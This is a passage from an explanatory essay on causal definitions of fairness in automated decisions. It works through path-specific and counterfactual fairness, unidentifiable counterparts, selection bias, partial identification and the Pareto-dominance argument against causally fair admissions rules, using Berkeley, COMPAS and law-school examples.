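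Bhadane and colleagues point out that the natural direct effect, like any average, can hide opposite wrongs that cancel. Suppose that engineering admitted 80 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, while English admitted 25 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men. At the men's rates, four fewer women would get into engineering and four more into English, so the natural direct effect is zero even though both departments take sex into account. At the women's rates, however, 69 men would get in instead of 54. One way to avoid the cancelling is to compute a separate controlled direct effect for each department, comparing the sexes as if everyone had applied to that department.

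### Which routes count as unfair?

Most real cases have more than two routes. A path-specific effect is the part of one variable's effect on another that travels only along chosen routes. To compute it, we change A along those routes and keep it at its original value along the others.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of a protected attribute on a decision along impermissible paths. In one of their examples, a construction agency hires workers, and sex may affect its decision directly, through the number of children an applicant has, or through a test of physical strength. They consider the direct path and the path through children unfair but the strength test reasonable, because the job is physically demanding. The same test could be discriminatory for an accountant. They call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue".

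Once someone has chosen the paths, their method finds the probability distribution closest to the real one in which the effect along those paths is zero, or within stated limits, and makes its predictions from that distribution. They tested it by predicting which COMPAS defendants would reoffend. They assumed, for illustration, that race may fairly affect the prediction through prior convictions, and removed only the direct effect. Accuracy fell from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. The result depends a lot on that assumption. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, prior convictions partly reflect where the police were.

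In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed labelling variables because they thought judging every path separately would be tedious. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a descendant of A, such as a person's name, that we think should not affect the decision. On what they call the sceptic's view, every path from A to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

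If department is a resolving variable and sex has no direct effect on admission, Berkeley did not discriminate. But someone who thinks the university gives certain departments few places because women apply to them could label department a proxy, and the same admissions would then be discriminatory. If nobody labels department as either, the sceptic objects to Berkeley's admissions and the benevolent observer does not, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

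Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that, even when everyone agrees on the labels, no criterion based only on how often the observed variables occur together can in general detect an effect that bypasses the resolving variables.

### One applicant, several comparators

Labelling a whole variable fair or unfair is awkward when it carries both fair and unfair influence from the protected attribute. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) correct only the unfair part. Under their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different along the unfair causal paths.

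For example, suppose that a department scores its applicants, and admits those with 10 points or more. A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, M is the strength of a school reference, and L is the number of mathematics courses taken since:

M = U₁ − A

L = M − 2A + U₂

score = M + L − A

Teachers write references that are one point weaker for girls than for boys of the same ability. A stronger reference leads students to take more mathematics courses, and women also choose two fewer than men with equally strong references. Finally, the department deducts a point from applicants for being women.

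One woman has M = 4 and L = 5, so her score is 8 and the department rejects her. Her background variables are U₁ = 5 and U₂ = 3. Suppose we consider the department's penalty and the teachers' bias unfair, but not women's own choice of courses. We then set A to 0 in the equations for M and the score, but leave it at 1 in the equation for L. Her reference becomes 5, her number of courses becomes 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, and her score becomes 11. This result depends on which routes we consider unfair.

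| Routes judged unfair | Reference | Courses | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 8 | Reject |
| The department's penalty | 4 | 5 | 9 | Reject |
| The penalty and the reference | 5 | 6 | 11 | Admit |
| All | 5 | 8 | 13 | Admit |

Each row is a different comparator for the same woman, and U₁ and U₂ are the same in every row. Under the basic definition, two people with the same background variables are alike. Once some routes are fair, sharing background variables is no longer enough to make two people alike, because a man and a woman who share them may then receive different decisions. Whether the department wronged this applicant depends on whether it has to make up for her teachers' bias, which the equations do not determine.

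Chiappa and Gillam mainly object that Nabi and Shpitser's method discards too much information. In predicting for this woman, it would average over all the values that M and L might take, and so ignore her own reference and courses. In a test on American census records, the task was to predict who earned over $50,000 without the direct effect of sex or its effect through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72 per cent accurate, compared with 82 per cent for an unconstrained predictor. Chiappa and Gillam's method reached about 80 per cent, but with longer training it fell to 74 per cent, no better than a trivial classifier.

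Chiappa and Gillam also used the Berkeley records, which they altered so that departments favoured men. A predictor using both sex and department was then 71.6 per cent accurate, and one using only department was 67.9 per cent accurate. Their own predictor was 67.1 per cent accurate, so it had removed the added bias while being only slightly less accurate than the department-only predictor. This is a fair test of the method, but it doesn't show whether the route through department is acceptable. They just describe that route as "not unfair".

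In *Simulating counterfactuals*, Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola (2023) in effect propose a general rule for choosing the routes, which is to hold fixed whatever directly affects the real outcome. Education directly affects how well someone does a job, so a female applicant's male counterpart keeps her education but may have a different first name. The rule is plausible for education but seems much less so for a salesman's accent, which may directly affect his sales only because customers are prejudiced. An employer could then reject him for his accent and still satisfy the definition of fairness.

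### Kruskal's objection and the 2025 reanalysis

The calculations so far assume that nothing unobserved affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel published in a 1977 book. He gave an example in which an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, made the comparison within departments misleading.

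Preparation can have the same effect. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to engineering. Half of the men are well prepared, while all of the women are, because the department's reputation puts off less-prepared women. The department admits 80 per cent of the well-prepared men, 40 per cent of the other men, and 60 per cent of the women. Men and women both have an admission rate of 60 per cent, yet a well-prepared woman is less likely to be admitted than a well-prepared man. Men and women can differ in preparation among applicants even if they are equally well prepared in the population as a whole, because both sex and preparation affect who applies.

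Bhadane and colleagues reanalysed the six largest departments while allowing for a hidden common cause of this kind. They still assumed that nothing hidden affects both sex and the other variables. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the following must hold for every department d:

maxₐ P(D = d, Ŷ = 1 | A = a) + maxₐ P(D = d, Ŷ = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1.

The reason is that if sex has no direct effect, each person either would or would not get into department d if they applied, whatever their sex. So the proportion of men (or of women) who apply to d and get in can't be larger than the proportion of people who would get in, and the proportion who apply and fail can't be larger than the proportion who would fail. The proportions who would get in and who would fail add up to 1. Bhadane and colleagues also proved that several definitions of having no direct effect, including Kusner and colleagues'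 second version, lead to the same test.

If the data violate the inequality, then under these assumptions sex has a direct effect. If the data satisfy it, some model without a direct effect fits them, but models with a direct effect may fit them too. Bhadane and colleagues sampled a million sets of admission probabilities that were plausible given the Berkeley data, and every set satisfied the inequality. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from the available data.

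None of the six departments received more than a third of either sex's applications, so the sum on the left could never exceed two-thirds. Berkeley would have passed the test even if every department had admitted all the men and none of the women. Only an implausibly strong hidden cause could explain away that pattern, but the test allows for hidden causes of any strength. Passing it is therefore no evidence that the departments were fair. Bickel's more favourable conclusion depends on there being no important hidden cause, and we can't confirm that from the admissions records.

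### Where the choice of paths comes from

Even a perfect estimate of the direct effect would not settle whether the path through department is fair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) treats the basic definition as the special case in which every path from A to the decision counts as unfair. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer that case to the others. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) states that the framework can accommodate any set of constraints, as long as the effects can be identified from the data, and does not defend a particular set. According to *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), the choice depends on ethical standards and context.

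There is a good case that leaving this choice open is an advantage. People who disagree about the invented university can agree that 10 points of its gap are direct and 18 are indirect, and then argue about whether it should be held responsible for the 18. That is a better argument than one about whether the university is biased. The answer can also vary with the setting. It should differ between a strength test for construction work and one for accounting, so a formula that gave the same answer for every job would be wrong about some of them.

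Westen's argument gives one reason to see this as a weakness. A judge who already knows which influences on a decision are legitimate has settled most of the moral question, and the graph only records the answer. An institution accused of discrimination can also label as fair the causal paths that would count as evidence against it, and the framework provides no grounds for rejecting that label.

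One arrow can also stand for several things. The arrow from sex to department at Berkeley might include women's own interests, discouragement from their teachers, and a department's reputation for treating women badly. (Some critics deny that department choice is a separate effect of sex at all, since they think it is part of what sex means socially.) If we call the whole arrow fair, we excuse the department for its own reputation, but if we call it unfair, we hold the department responsible for what applicants like to study. We could split the arrow by adding variables, but we would have to suspect where the wrong lies to know which ones to add, so moral judgement affects how people draw the graph as well as how they label it.

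## Can data show what a person would have been like in another group?

Even if everyone agreed on the causal graph and on which routes count as unfair, an auditor would still have to compare the decision a person received with the one their counterpart would have received. Nobody can observe the counterpart's record, so the auditor must compute it from data about other people.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* calls a causal quantity identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. The plant's height without fertiliser failed this test, and the same happens with people.

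### One score, many counterparts

Suppose members of group 0 average 60 on a test and members of group 1 average 50. Scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10. A woman in group 1 scores 60, and a college that admits everyone with 65 or more turns her down. Would the college have admitted her if she had been in group 0?

X₀ is the score a person would get in group 0, and X₁ is the score they would get in group 1. These are the person's two potential scores, and we only ever see one. The problem is easiest if we assume that people in group 1 would have had the same distribution of scores as group 0 if they had been in it, and the other way round. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees it, because chance alone decides who gets which treatment.

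Ignorability gives us the distribution of X₀ and the distribution of X₁, but not the correlation between them, r. If the two potential scores are jointly normal, the score of the woman's counterpart is normal too, with

mean = 60 + 10r and standard deviation = 10√(1 − r²).

She is 10 points above her own group's average, and r is the share of that lead she could expect to keep.

| r | Mean of counterpart's score | Standard deviation | Chance that the counterpart reaches 65 |
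|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 8.7 | 50% |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 31% |

So her complaint that she would have got in as a member of group 0 is certainly true in the first row, as likely to be true as false in the second, and probably false in the third.

Each row corresponds to a different structural equation. With r = 1, the equation is X = 60 − 10A + U, where a single background variable U has the same effect in both groups. With r = 0, it is X = 60 + U₀ for people in group 0 and X = 50 + U₁ for people in group 1, where U₀ and U₁ are unrelated. That might happen if the two groups went to schools that rewarded entirely different talents.

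No experiment reveals r. If a researcher could assign babies to the two groups at random and test them all at eighteen, the researcher would learn the distribution of X₀ from one half and of X₁ from the other, but both distributions would look the same whatever r was. Testing more people would estimate the distributions more precisely but would still not give both scores for any one person. A doctor can give a patient a headache pill one month and withhold it the next, and assume that the two months are alike, but a person can't grow up once in each group.

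Silva makes the same point about the equations. An equation with one error term for all values of A and an equation with a separate error term for each value can fit every possible experiment equally well, yet the choice between them affects which predictors are counterfactually fair. He also quotes a warning from the 2017 paper, that structural equations are in general "unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available". The statistician Philip Dawid has called such assumptions metaphysical for this reason, though he accepts that counterfactual models have some genuine uses. (Dawid's complaint is partly that the counterpart may not exist. Here I assume that it does, and that we just don't know its score.)

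In practice, researchers usually choose r = 1, and they can easily do so without noticing. They assume it whenever they use a model with a single error term in each equation, or match a person to someone at the same rank in the other group. Silva remarks that even experts can misread X = A + ε, because ε looks like ordinary noise but stands for a quantity assumed to be the same for the person in either group.

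### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

If counterparts cannot be known, one option is to replace them with something that can be checked against data. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this replacement loses very little. They offered two theorems, both of which assume that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute.

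The first is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The argument is the same as for Berkeley. Because the background variables are independent, members of group 1, if moved to group 0, would get the same mix of predictions as the actual members of group 0.

The second theorem goes in the other direction. They claim that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be modified into a method for estimating background variables plus a predictor that is counterfactually fair. Their two-line proof sets the estimated background variable u equal to the original predictor's output for a person, and has the new predictor output u. Demographic parity guarantees that u is independent of A, as a background variable should be. Since an intervention on A doesn't change background variables, u and the prediction stay the same.

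Suppose the college replaces each test score with the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the applicant's group average. (One of the benchmark algorithms that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend does this and then rescales the result.) Both groups now average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the new scores satisfy demographic parity for every value of r. The woman who scored 60 gets +1. Her counterpart also gets +1 if r = 1, but averages only +0.5 if r = 0.5, and 0 if r = 0. So the predictor is counterfactually fair when r = 1, but not when r = 0.5 or r = 0. Silva uses essentially this example as a counterexample to the second theorem.

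Silva locates the mistake in the step that defines u. A background variable should be something about the person that stays fixed when A changes, but the proof gives that name to a number the predictor produced, an error he calls reification. For example, a college that admits the top half of group 0 and the bottom half of group 1 satisfies demographic parity, so the proof applies to it, and "admitted" becomes the background variable. A strong applicant from group 0 then has a weak applicant from group 1 as a counterpart only because the college admitted both.

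Rosenblatt and Witter call their construction trivial, and they note that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once somebody else has specified the causal model. Their theorem assumes they can build any model they like. But Kusner and colleagues defined fairness relative to a model that somebody puts forward as a description of the world, so a theorem about a model chosen to make the predictor pass does not support the title of Rosenblatt and Witter's paper. Silva restates the result as saying that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, which he considers far less interesting. Even assuming r = 1 is not enough, since the college that admits the bottom half of group 1 is still unfair in that case. We also have to restrict the predictor, for example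 to a linear function of A and X that rises with X.

I think Silva wins this argument, but one troubling point from the other side still stands. If a predictor satisfies demographic parity and ignorability holds, we can always pair people across the groups who receive the same prediction and declare them counterparts. That pairing is consistent with every observation and every experiment. An institution accused of unfairness could therefore produce a causal model in which its predictor is fair, and no data would refute the model. Silva points out that an adversary can also pick a model that explains the same data but in which the predictor is unfair. We have to choose between these models using what we know about schools, tests and people.

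The first theorem is correct but covers fewer cases than it seems to. It fails if the predictor uses something that is correlated with A but not caused by it, like the mother's race in the earlier example. It also has no simple analogue for path-specific fairness, where a university may admit men and women at different rates because of a causal path that everyone accepts.

Generali Lince and colleagues have since proved a more exact relation. In their model, where the counterpart shares the person's ability but not their luck, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity at each level of ability. This condition rules out a college admitting the best applicants from one group and the worst from the other, which ordinary demographic parity permits. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group and that the analyst can recover ability from the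 record, so the untestable part of the problem is now estimating ability.

### Settings that match each group criterion

A more careful way to connect counterfactual fairness and group fairness is to ask how the records came about. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe three settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to one of the standard group criteria.

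| How the records go wrong | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The protected attribute affects how the outcome is recorded | Police and prosecutors pursue more of the crimes committed by one race | Demographic parity |
| The attribute and the outcome both affect who is in the data | Laboratory results exist mainly for people who are ill or well off | Equalized odds |
| The attribute and the predictors both affect who is in the data | A bank has repayment records only for the kinds of people who became its customers | Calibration |

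The reasoning is the same in each row. A counterfactually fair predictor relies only on the part of a person's record that A does not affect. In the first setting, nothing connects that part to A, so the predictions are independent of A. In the second, the way people enter the data connects that part to A, but only through the outcome, so the connection disappears among people with the same outcome. In the third, A and the outcome are connected only through the part of the record that the predictor uses, so once we know the prediction, A gives no further information about the outcome.

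Anthis and Veitch tested this on census records of income. They invented a protected attribute, assigned it at random, let it alter a recorded feature, and then introduced each kind of bias. The table shows how far their counterfactually fair predictor was from meeting each criterion, where 0 means it met it exactly.

| Bias introduced | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
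| Recording of the outcome | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The pattern is clear, though the simulation had the assumptions built into it. They also proved that in the third setting, and in the second if the outcome is equally common with and without the bias, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is the most accurate of all predictors on unbiased data, which is the right population for measuring accuracy.

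This result helps with the COMPAS dispute, in which the two sides relied on criteria that cannot both hold. If race affects only which crimes the police record, demographic parity is the criterion to check, and neither side was using it. But the result depends on what Anthis and Veitch call a purely spurious association, which roughly means that the attribute does not affect the true outcome. Someone who thinks that racism makes people poorer, and that poverty leads to some crime, will reject that assumption.

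The equivalence also requires faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. Researchers usually defend this assumption by saying that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, but a developer who trains a predictor to satisfy demographic parity can cause it deliberately. For example, subtracting each group's average from the test score cancels the effect of A by design, and we saw that the standardised score can still be unfair to the woman who scored 60. So I would put some weight on a group criterion as a test of a predictor that nobody had adjusted to pass it, and much less on Anthis and Veitch's proposal to achieve counterfactual fairness by enforcing the criterion.

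### Who gets into the data

Everything so far has assumed ignorability. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) argues that this assumption is usually false for the data institutions hold. In the law-school survey, ignorability would mean that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have been just like the women who applied. Every one would still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied. In the 1950s, most men at college would probably not have been there if they had been born female.

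Suppose that in the test example r is 1, so that everybody would score exactly 10 points more in group 0 than in group 1, but only people who score at least 55 apply. The applicants from group 0 then average 65.1 and those from group 1 average 61.4. An analyst who has only the applicants' records will see a gap of 3.7 points instead of 10, because most members of group 1 with low scores are missing.

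For example, an applicant from group 1 might score 61.4, her group's average. The analyst's model estimates that she would have scored 65.1 in group 0, which is that group's average. The true figure is 71.4, higher than the scores of about four-fifths of group 0.

Fawkes and colleagues feared this for the law-school applicant with a disability, because the usual model predicts that without her disability she would have resembled the average applicant who doesn't have one. Silva replied that a fair predictor would still rank her above an applicant with the same grades and no disability, as long as nobody does better with the disability than without it.

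Both sides are partly right. In the test example, suppose a predictor averages each person's two potential scores, and two applicants, one from each group, both scored 60. With the analyst's model, the group 1 applicant gets 61.8 and the group 0 applicant gets 58.2. The group 1 applicant comes out ahead, as Silva said she would. With the true model they would get 65 and 55, so the analyst has made little more than a third of the correction she is owed. Silva's condition determines the order of the two applicants but not the size of the gap between them. He doesn't dispute the general point about selection. He calls the paper excellent and thinks that, if anything, it doesn't go far enough.

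Fawkes and colleagues also found a way to show that ignorability fails in a particular dataset. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the data. They assume that ignorability holds in the whole population, which is plausible for sex at birth. It then holds within the data only if, for every person,

P(S = 1 as a woman) / P(S = 1 among women) = P(S = 1 as a man) / P(S = 1 among men).

Changing a person's sex may change their chance of being in the data only by the same factor that separates the two sexes overall.

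They applied this to Adult, a set of American census records used constantly in fairness research. Women were 0.475 times as likely as men to be included, so every woman's male counterpart would need to have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included as she was. Adult includes everyone in the census who met certain conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than $100. A woman who met them was certain to be included, so her counterpart would have needed an impossible probability of about 210 per cent. So no causal model of the usual kind, in which background variables are independent and nothing causes sex, can get the counterfactuals in this dataset right. Chiappa and Gillam's census experiment used the same records, and its method requires a model of that kind.

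This also changes the relation to demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair according to a model of the usual kind will satisfy demographic parity in the data, and they conclude that in many cases this is all it achieves. A predictor that is fair according to the true model might not satisfy demographic parity. In the test example, such a predictor would rate applicants from group 1 higher on average, because they scored an average of 11.4 points above the mean for everyone in their group, while applicants from group 0 scored an average of 5.1 points above theirs.

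An analyst can avoid the problem by using a census or a random sample of the population, but banks and law schools rarely have either. For race, even a census would not be enough, because a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's wealth, education and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues therefore leave race out of their formal analysis.

### Being fair under several models at once

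Shortly after proposing counterfactual fairness, Russell, Kusner and their two colleagues published *When Worlds Collide*, which presents a method for cases where people disagree about the causal model. The method trains a single predictor to be approximately fair under every model in a list of candidates. For each model, the predictions for a person and their counterpart must differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

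Russell and colleagues need this tolerance because exact fairness under several models leaves almost no information to predict with. If r = 1, the woman who scored 60 must get the same prediction as someone in group 0 who scored 70. If r = 0.5, her counterpart might have had any score, so a match is guaranteed only if everyone in group 0 gets the same prediction. They observe that, in the limit of adding more models, only a predictor that ignores the record is fair under all of them.

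The method is useful when it allows some tolerance, ε. On the COMPAS data, the researchers used two models that differed in whether certain features affected the COMPAS score. As they relaxed ε, their classifiers predicted reoffending almost as accurately as classifiers with no fairness constraint. They rejected the alternative of averaging over the models because the averaged prediction for a given person could be very unfair under one of the models, or even all of them. A regulator may well want to limit the worst case.

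A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still requires a finite list of known candidate models and that the paper does not explain where to get them. The objection seems reasonable. The method can settle a disagreement between two experts who have each written down their equations, but it does not protect against both of them being wrong.

### Bounds

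Another option, called partial identification, is to compute the range of answers consistent with the data. The data don't rule out a negative r, and at r = −1 the counterpart of the woman who scored 60 would score exactly 50. The chance that she would have got in as a member of group 0 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, which makes the range useless in her case.

For her group as a whole, the range is narrow. About 7 in every 100 members of group 1 reach the college's threshold of 65, and about 31 would have reached it if they had been in group 0. The college already admits at most 7 of those 31, so between 24 and 31 of them are among the 93 it rejects. This means that between 26 and 33 per cent of the rejected members of group 1 would have got in as members of group 0. This result requires ignorability but no assumption about r. The data can therefore show that the college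 owes something to about a quarter to a third of the people in group 1 it rejected, but can't identify those people.

*Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) proves bounds of this sort for explanations of decisions such as loan refusals, when the analyst knows the separate distributions of the actual and hypothetical outcomes but not their joint distribution. For continuous quantities, the bounds apply to events, such as an income within a certain range, not to exact values.

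*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general method and applies it to COMPAS. An algorithm first learns a causal graph from the data, with some help from background knowledge. The method then draws thousands of combinations of equations and background variables that fit both the graph and the data, computes the fairness measure for each, and reports the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. The computation is feasible because every recorded variable takes only a few values. The researchers prove that a background variable with a limited number of possible values (17 in the analysis of race) can reproduce anything a more complicated one could.

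A woman charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would have been between 8 and 47 percentage points more likely to get a high risk score as a man. For a woman with the same charge but more than two priors, the range was from 36 points less likely to 7 points more likely, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The learned graph contained no causal path from race to the score, so COMPAS automatically satisfied the basic definition of counterfactual fairness for race. Rho and colleagues instead attributed a difference of 23 to 28 points to hidden common causes of race and the score, such as where people live, and argue that this difference should also count as unfair.

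These ranges are narrower than true worst-case bounds. They leave out 5 per cent of the sampled models, and the starting probabilities the analyst chose affect which models the method samples most often. The method also assumes that the graph is correct.

### Sensitivity analysis

When researchers first linked smoking to lung cancer, sceptics suggested that some hidden factor caused both. The statistician Jerome Cornfield asked how strong such a factor would have to be to explain the link. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply the same idea to fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*.

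One study starts with a guessed model of law-school data, in which race affects college grades and entrance exam scores, grades also affect exam scores, and the error terms for grades and scores are independent. It trains a predictor that is fair under this model. It then fits a second model in which a hidden cause, perhaps the quality of a student's school, makes the two error terms correlated. The study uses this second model to generate a counterpart of another race for each student, and measures how much the predictions for students and their counterparts differ. Repeating this with increasingly strong correlations shows how quickly the fairness guarantee breaks down, and an expert can judge which strengths are plausible.

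In the law-school data, unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, then stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of British health-service staff, where the task was to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation. In both cases, the fair predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that did not. I would not rely on that comparison, because they measured the ordinary predictors differently, by how far each one's predictions for real people were from the fair predictor's.

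They vary the correlation between two features, grades and exam results, not r, the correlation between one person's two potential scores on the same test. Their equations add a single error term to each feature, so r equals 1 throughout, and the analysis cannot show how much depends on this value of r.

### Uncertainty about the graph

Another remedy does not assume that the analyst knows the causal graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to check by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* resamples the data many times, runs a graph-search algorithm on each sample, and collects every graph that fits the results and the analyst's background knowledge. It then fits equations to each graph and computes how often a classifier's decision would switch if the protected attribute changed, which gives a range of switch rates across the collected graphs.

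In a simulation with a protected attribute A and two features, the range for one classifier was 0 to 60 per cent when the analyst supplied no background knowledge. It narrowed to between 50 and 67 per cent when the analyst specified only that the features could not cause A. When the analyst instead forbade any arrow from A to the first feature, the range fell to between 0 and 7 per cent. A single prohibition can therefore produce a confident verdict in either direction. The procedure makes this dependence on the analyst's assumptions easy to see, which is a good reason to use it.

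The same thing happens with real people in the court records from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. With race, age and sex placed first in the causal order, the procedure found that 27 to 42 per cent of the white defendants whom three new classifiers predicted would not reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been Black. For one classifier, the figure was 28.8 per cent in every graph. None of the classifiers used race as an input, so the changes in prediction must all come from features that the graphs treat as effects of race.

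Rho and colleagues used the same source, and their graph has no causal route from race to the COMPAS score, even through prior offences. The two audits examine different predictors, but they also treat the link between race and criminal records differently. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* assumes that there are no hidden variables, so once race comes first in the causal order, any link between race and prior offences must be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues' method allows hidden common causes and can attribute the link to them. Both audits report a narrow range for race, but *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* finds widespread counterfactual unfairness, while Rho and colleagues find none under the basic definition. The court records alone cannot show which treatment of the link is correct.

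## What happens to decisions that must be counterfactually fair?

Suppose a college had the right causal model, knew how race affects every applicant's record, and required its own admissions to be counterfactually fair. Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel studied this case in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. In their main example, the best the college can do is admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test score.

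### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to a target group, a race that the college would like to see better represented. Race A affects an applicant's educational opportunities E, which affect their preparation for college M. Opportunities and preparation both affect the score T on an admissions test:

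E = 1 − A + U₁

M = E + U₂

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U₃

Here A is 1 for the target group and 0 for everyone else, and the three background terms are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These equations give an average test score of 51 in the target group and 60 outside it. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. An applicant's chance of graduating depends on preparation and on whether the college admits them.

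The people who run the college all want more graduates, but they differ in how much they care about diversity. Each of them values a place given to an applicant at

(chance of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or more and varies from one decision-maker to another. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about graduation. Someone with λ = 0.25 is indifferent between a target-group applicant with a 50 per cent chance of graduating and another applicant with a 75 per cent chance.

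### Rules that every decision-maker would reject

An admissions rule is Pareto dominated if at least one decision-maker prefers another rule that fits the number of places, and no decision-maker prefers the original. It is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them prefer the other rule.

For example, suppose a college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, 0 and 1, where group 1 is the target group. Sixty applicants in group 0 and 40 in group 1 have high scores, and the rest have low scores. High scorers have an 80 per cent chance of graduating if admitted, and low scorers have a 40 per cent chance.

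| Rule | Places for group 1 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | 50 | 60 |
| Admit 45 high scorers from group 0, and 40 high and 15 low scorers from group 1 | 55 | 74 |
| Admit the 100 high scorers | 40 | 80 |

Drawing lots is strongly Pareto dominated, because the rule with 55 places for group 1 gives more diversity and more graduates. Neither of the remaining two rules dominates the other. Decision-makers with λ below 0.4 prefer to admit the 100 high scorers, and those with λ above 0.4 prefer to give group 1 55 places.

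The paper's first theorem is that, for almost every distribution of applicants and their counterparts, any causally fair rule is strongly Pareto dominated. The theorem covers the basic definition, path-specific fairness, and two causal criteria of a different kind. One of those two criteria requires the college to admit the same proportion of each group's applicants who would graduate if admitted.

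We can see why this holds for counterfactual fairness in two steps. All the decision-makers rank applicants within a group by their chance of graduating. If a rule rejects one applicant and admits another from the same group with a lower chance, swapping them raises the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity the same. So a rule that is not dominated must have a cut-off for each group, admitting everyone above it and nobody below it.

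Cut-offs are almost never counterfactually fair. An applicant above the cut-off is certain of a place, so their counterpart in the other group must be too. This means every score the counterpart might have received must be above that group's cut-off. The rule is unfair to any applicant whose counterpart might have fallen on the other side of the cut-off.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. Nilforoshan and colleagues compare the chance of an exception to a dart's chance of hitting the exact centre of a target. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change in the distribution would remove them. The theorem also assumes that applicants do not bunch at the same value. If many of them tie at a cut-off, the college can choose what fraction of them to admit, which sometimes lets it satisfy a causal criterion without sacrificing its other goals.

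The theorem concerns decision-makers who care only about graduation and diversity, so it doesn't refute someone who believes that the college owes each applicant the decision their counterpart would have received, even if fewer students graduate as a result. Nilforoshan and colleagues would reject this view because they recommend judging rules by their expected outcomes, but the theorem itself gives no reason to reject it. People who believe in rights usually accept that respecting them can lead to worse outcomes. The lottery is more troubling, because it is hard to see which applicant has a right to it.

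### Why the definition leads to a lottery

To derive the lottery, we need to know how the small college's applicants would have scored in the other group. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 36 would score high in either group, 24 only in group 0, 4 only in group 1, and 36 in neither. These numbers match the 60 high scorers in group 0 and the 40 in group 1.

There are four types of applicant, since each is in group 0 or 1 and has a high (H) or low (L) score. Write d(0, H) for the probability that the college admits a high scorer from group 0, and likewise for the other types. The college can't tell what score a given applicant would have had in the other group. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires each type's chance of a place to equal the average chance of its possible counterparts:

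d(0, H) = 0.6 × d(1, H) + 0.4 × d(1, L)

d(0, L) = 0.1 × d(1, H) + 0.9 × d(1, L)

d(1, H) = 0.9 × d(0, H) + 0.1 × d(0, L)

d(1, L) = 0.4 × d(0, H) + 0.6 × d(0, L)

In the top line, for example, 60 of every 100 people would score high in group 0, and 36 of those 60 would also score high in group 1.

At least one of the four types has the highest chance of a place. Suppose it is type (0, H), and let p be its chance, d(0, H). The top equation makes p an average of d(1, H) and d(1, L). Neither of these can be more than p, so their average can only be p if both equal p. The equation for d(0, L) then makes it an average of p and p, so it also equals p. All four types therefore have the same chance of a place, which is one half because the college has places for half its applicants.

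The argument works whichever type starts with the highest chance. The percentages don't matter either, as long as every type has some chance of either score in the other group. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a version for continuous scores, which applies to their simulated college. The college still has to hold a lottery even if it objects only to the path from race through educational opportunities to the test score, and accepts race's influence through preparation.

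Adding information to the record does not necessarily help. If the committee also knew each applicant's age, and race had no effect on age, the definition would let it use age but not the test score. The committee could then admit the oldest half of the applicants and still be counterfactually fair.

### When changing group shifts every score by the same amount

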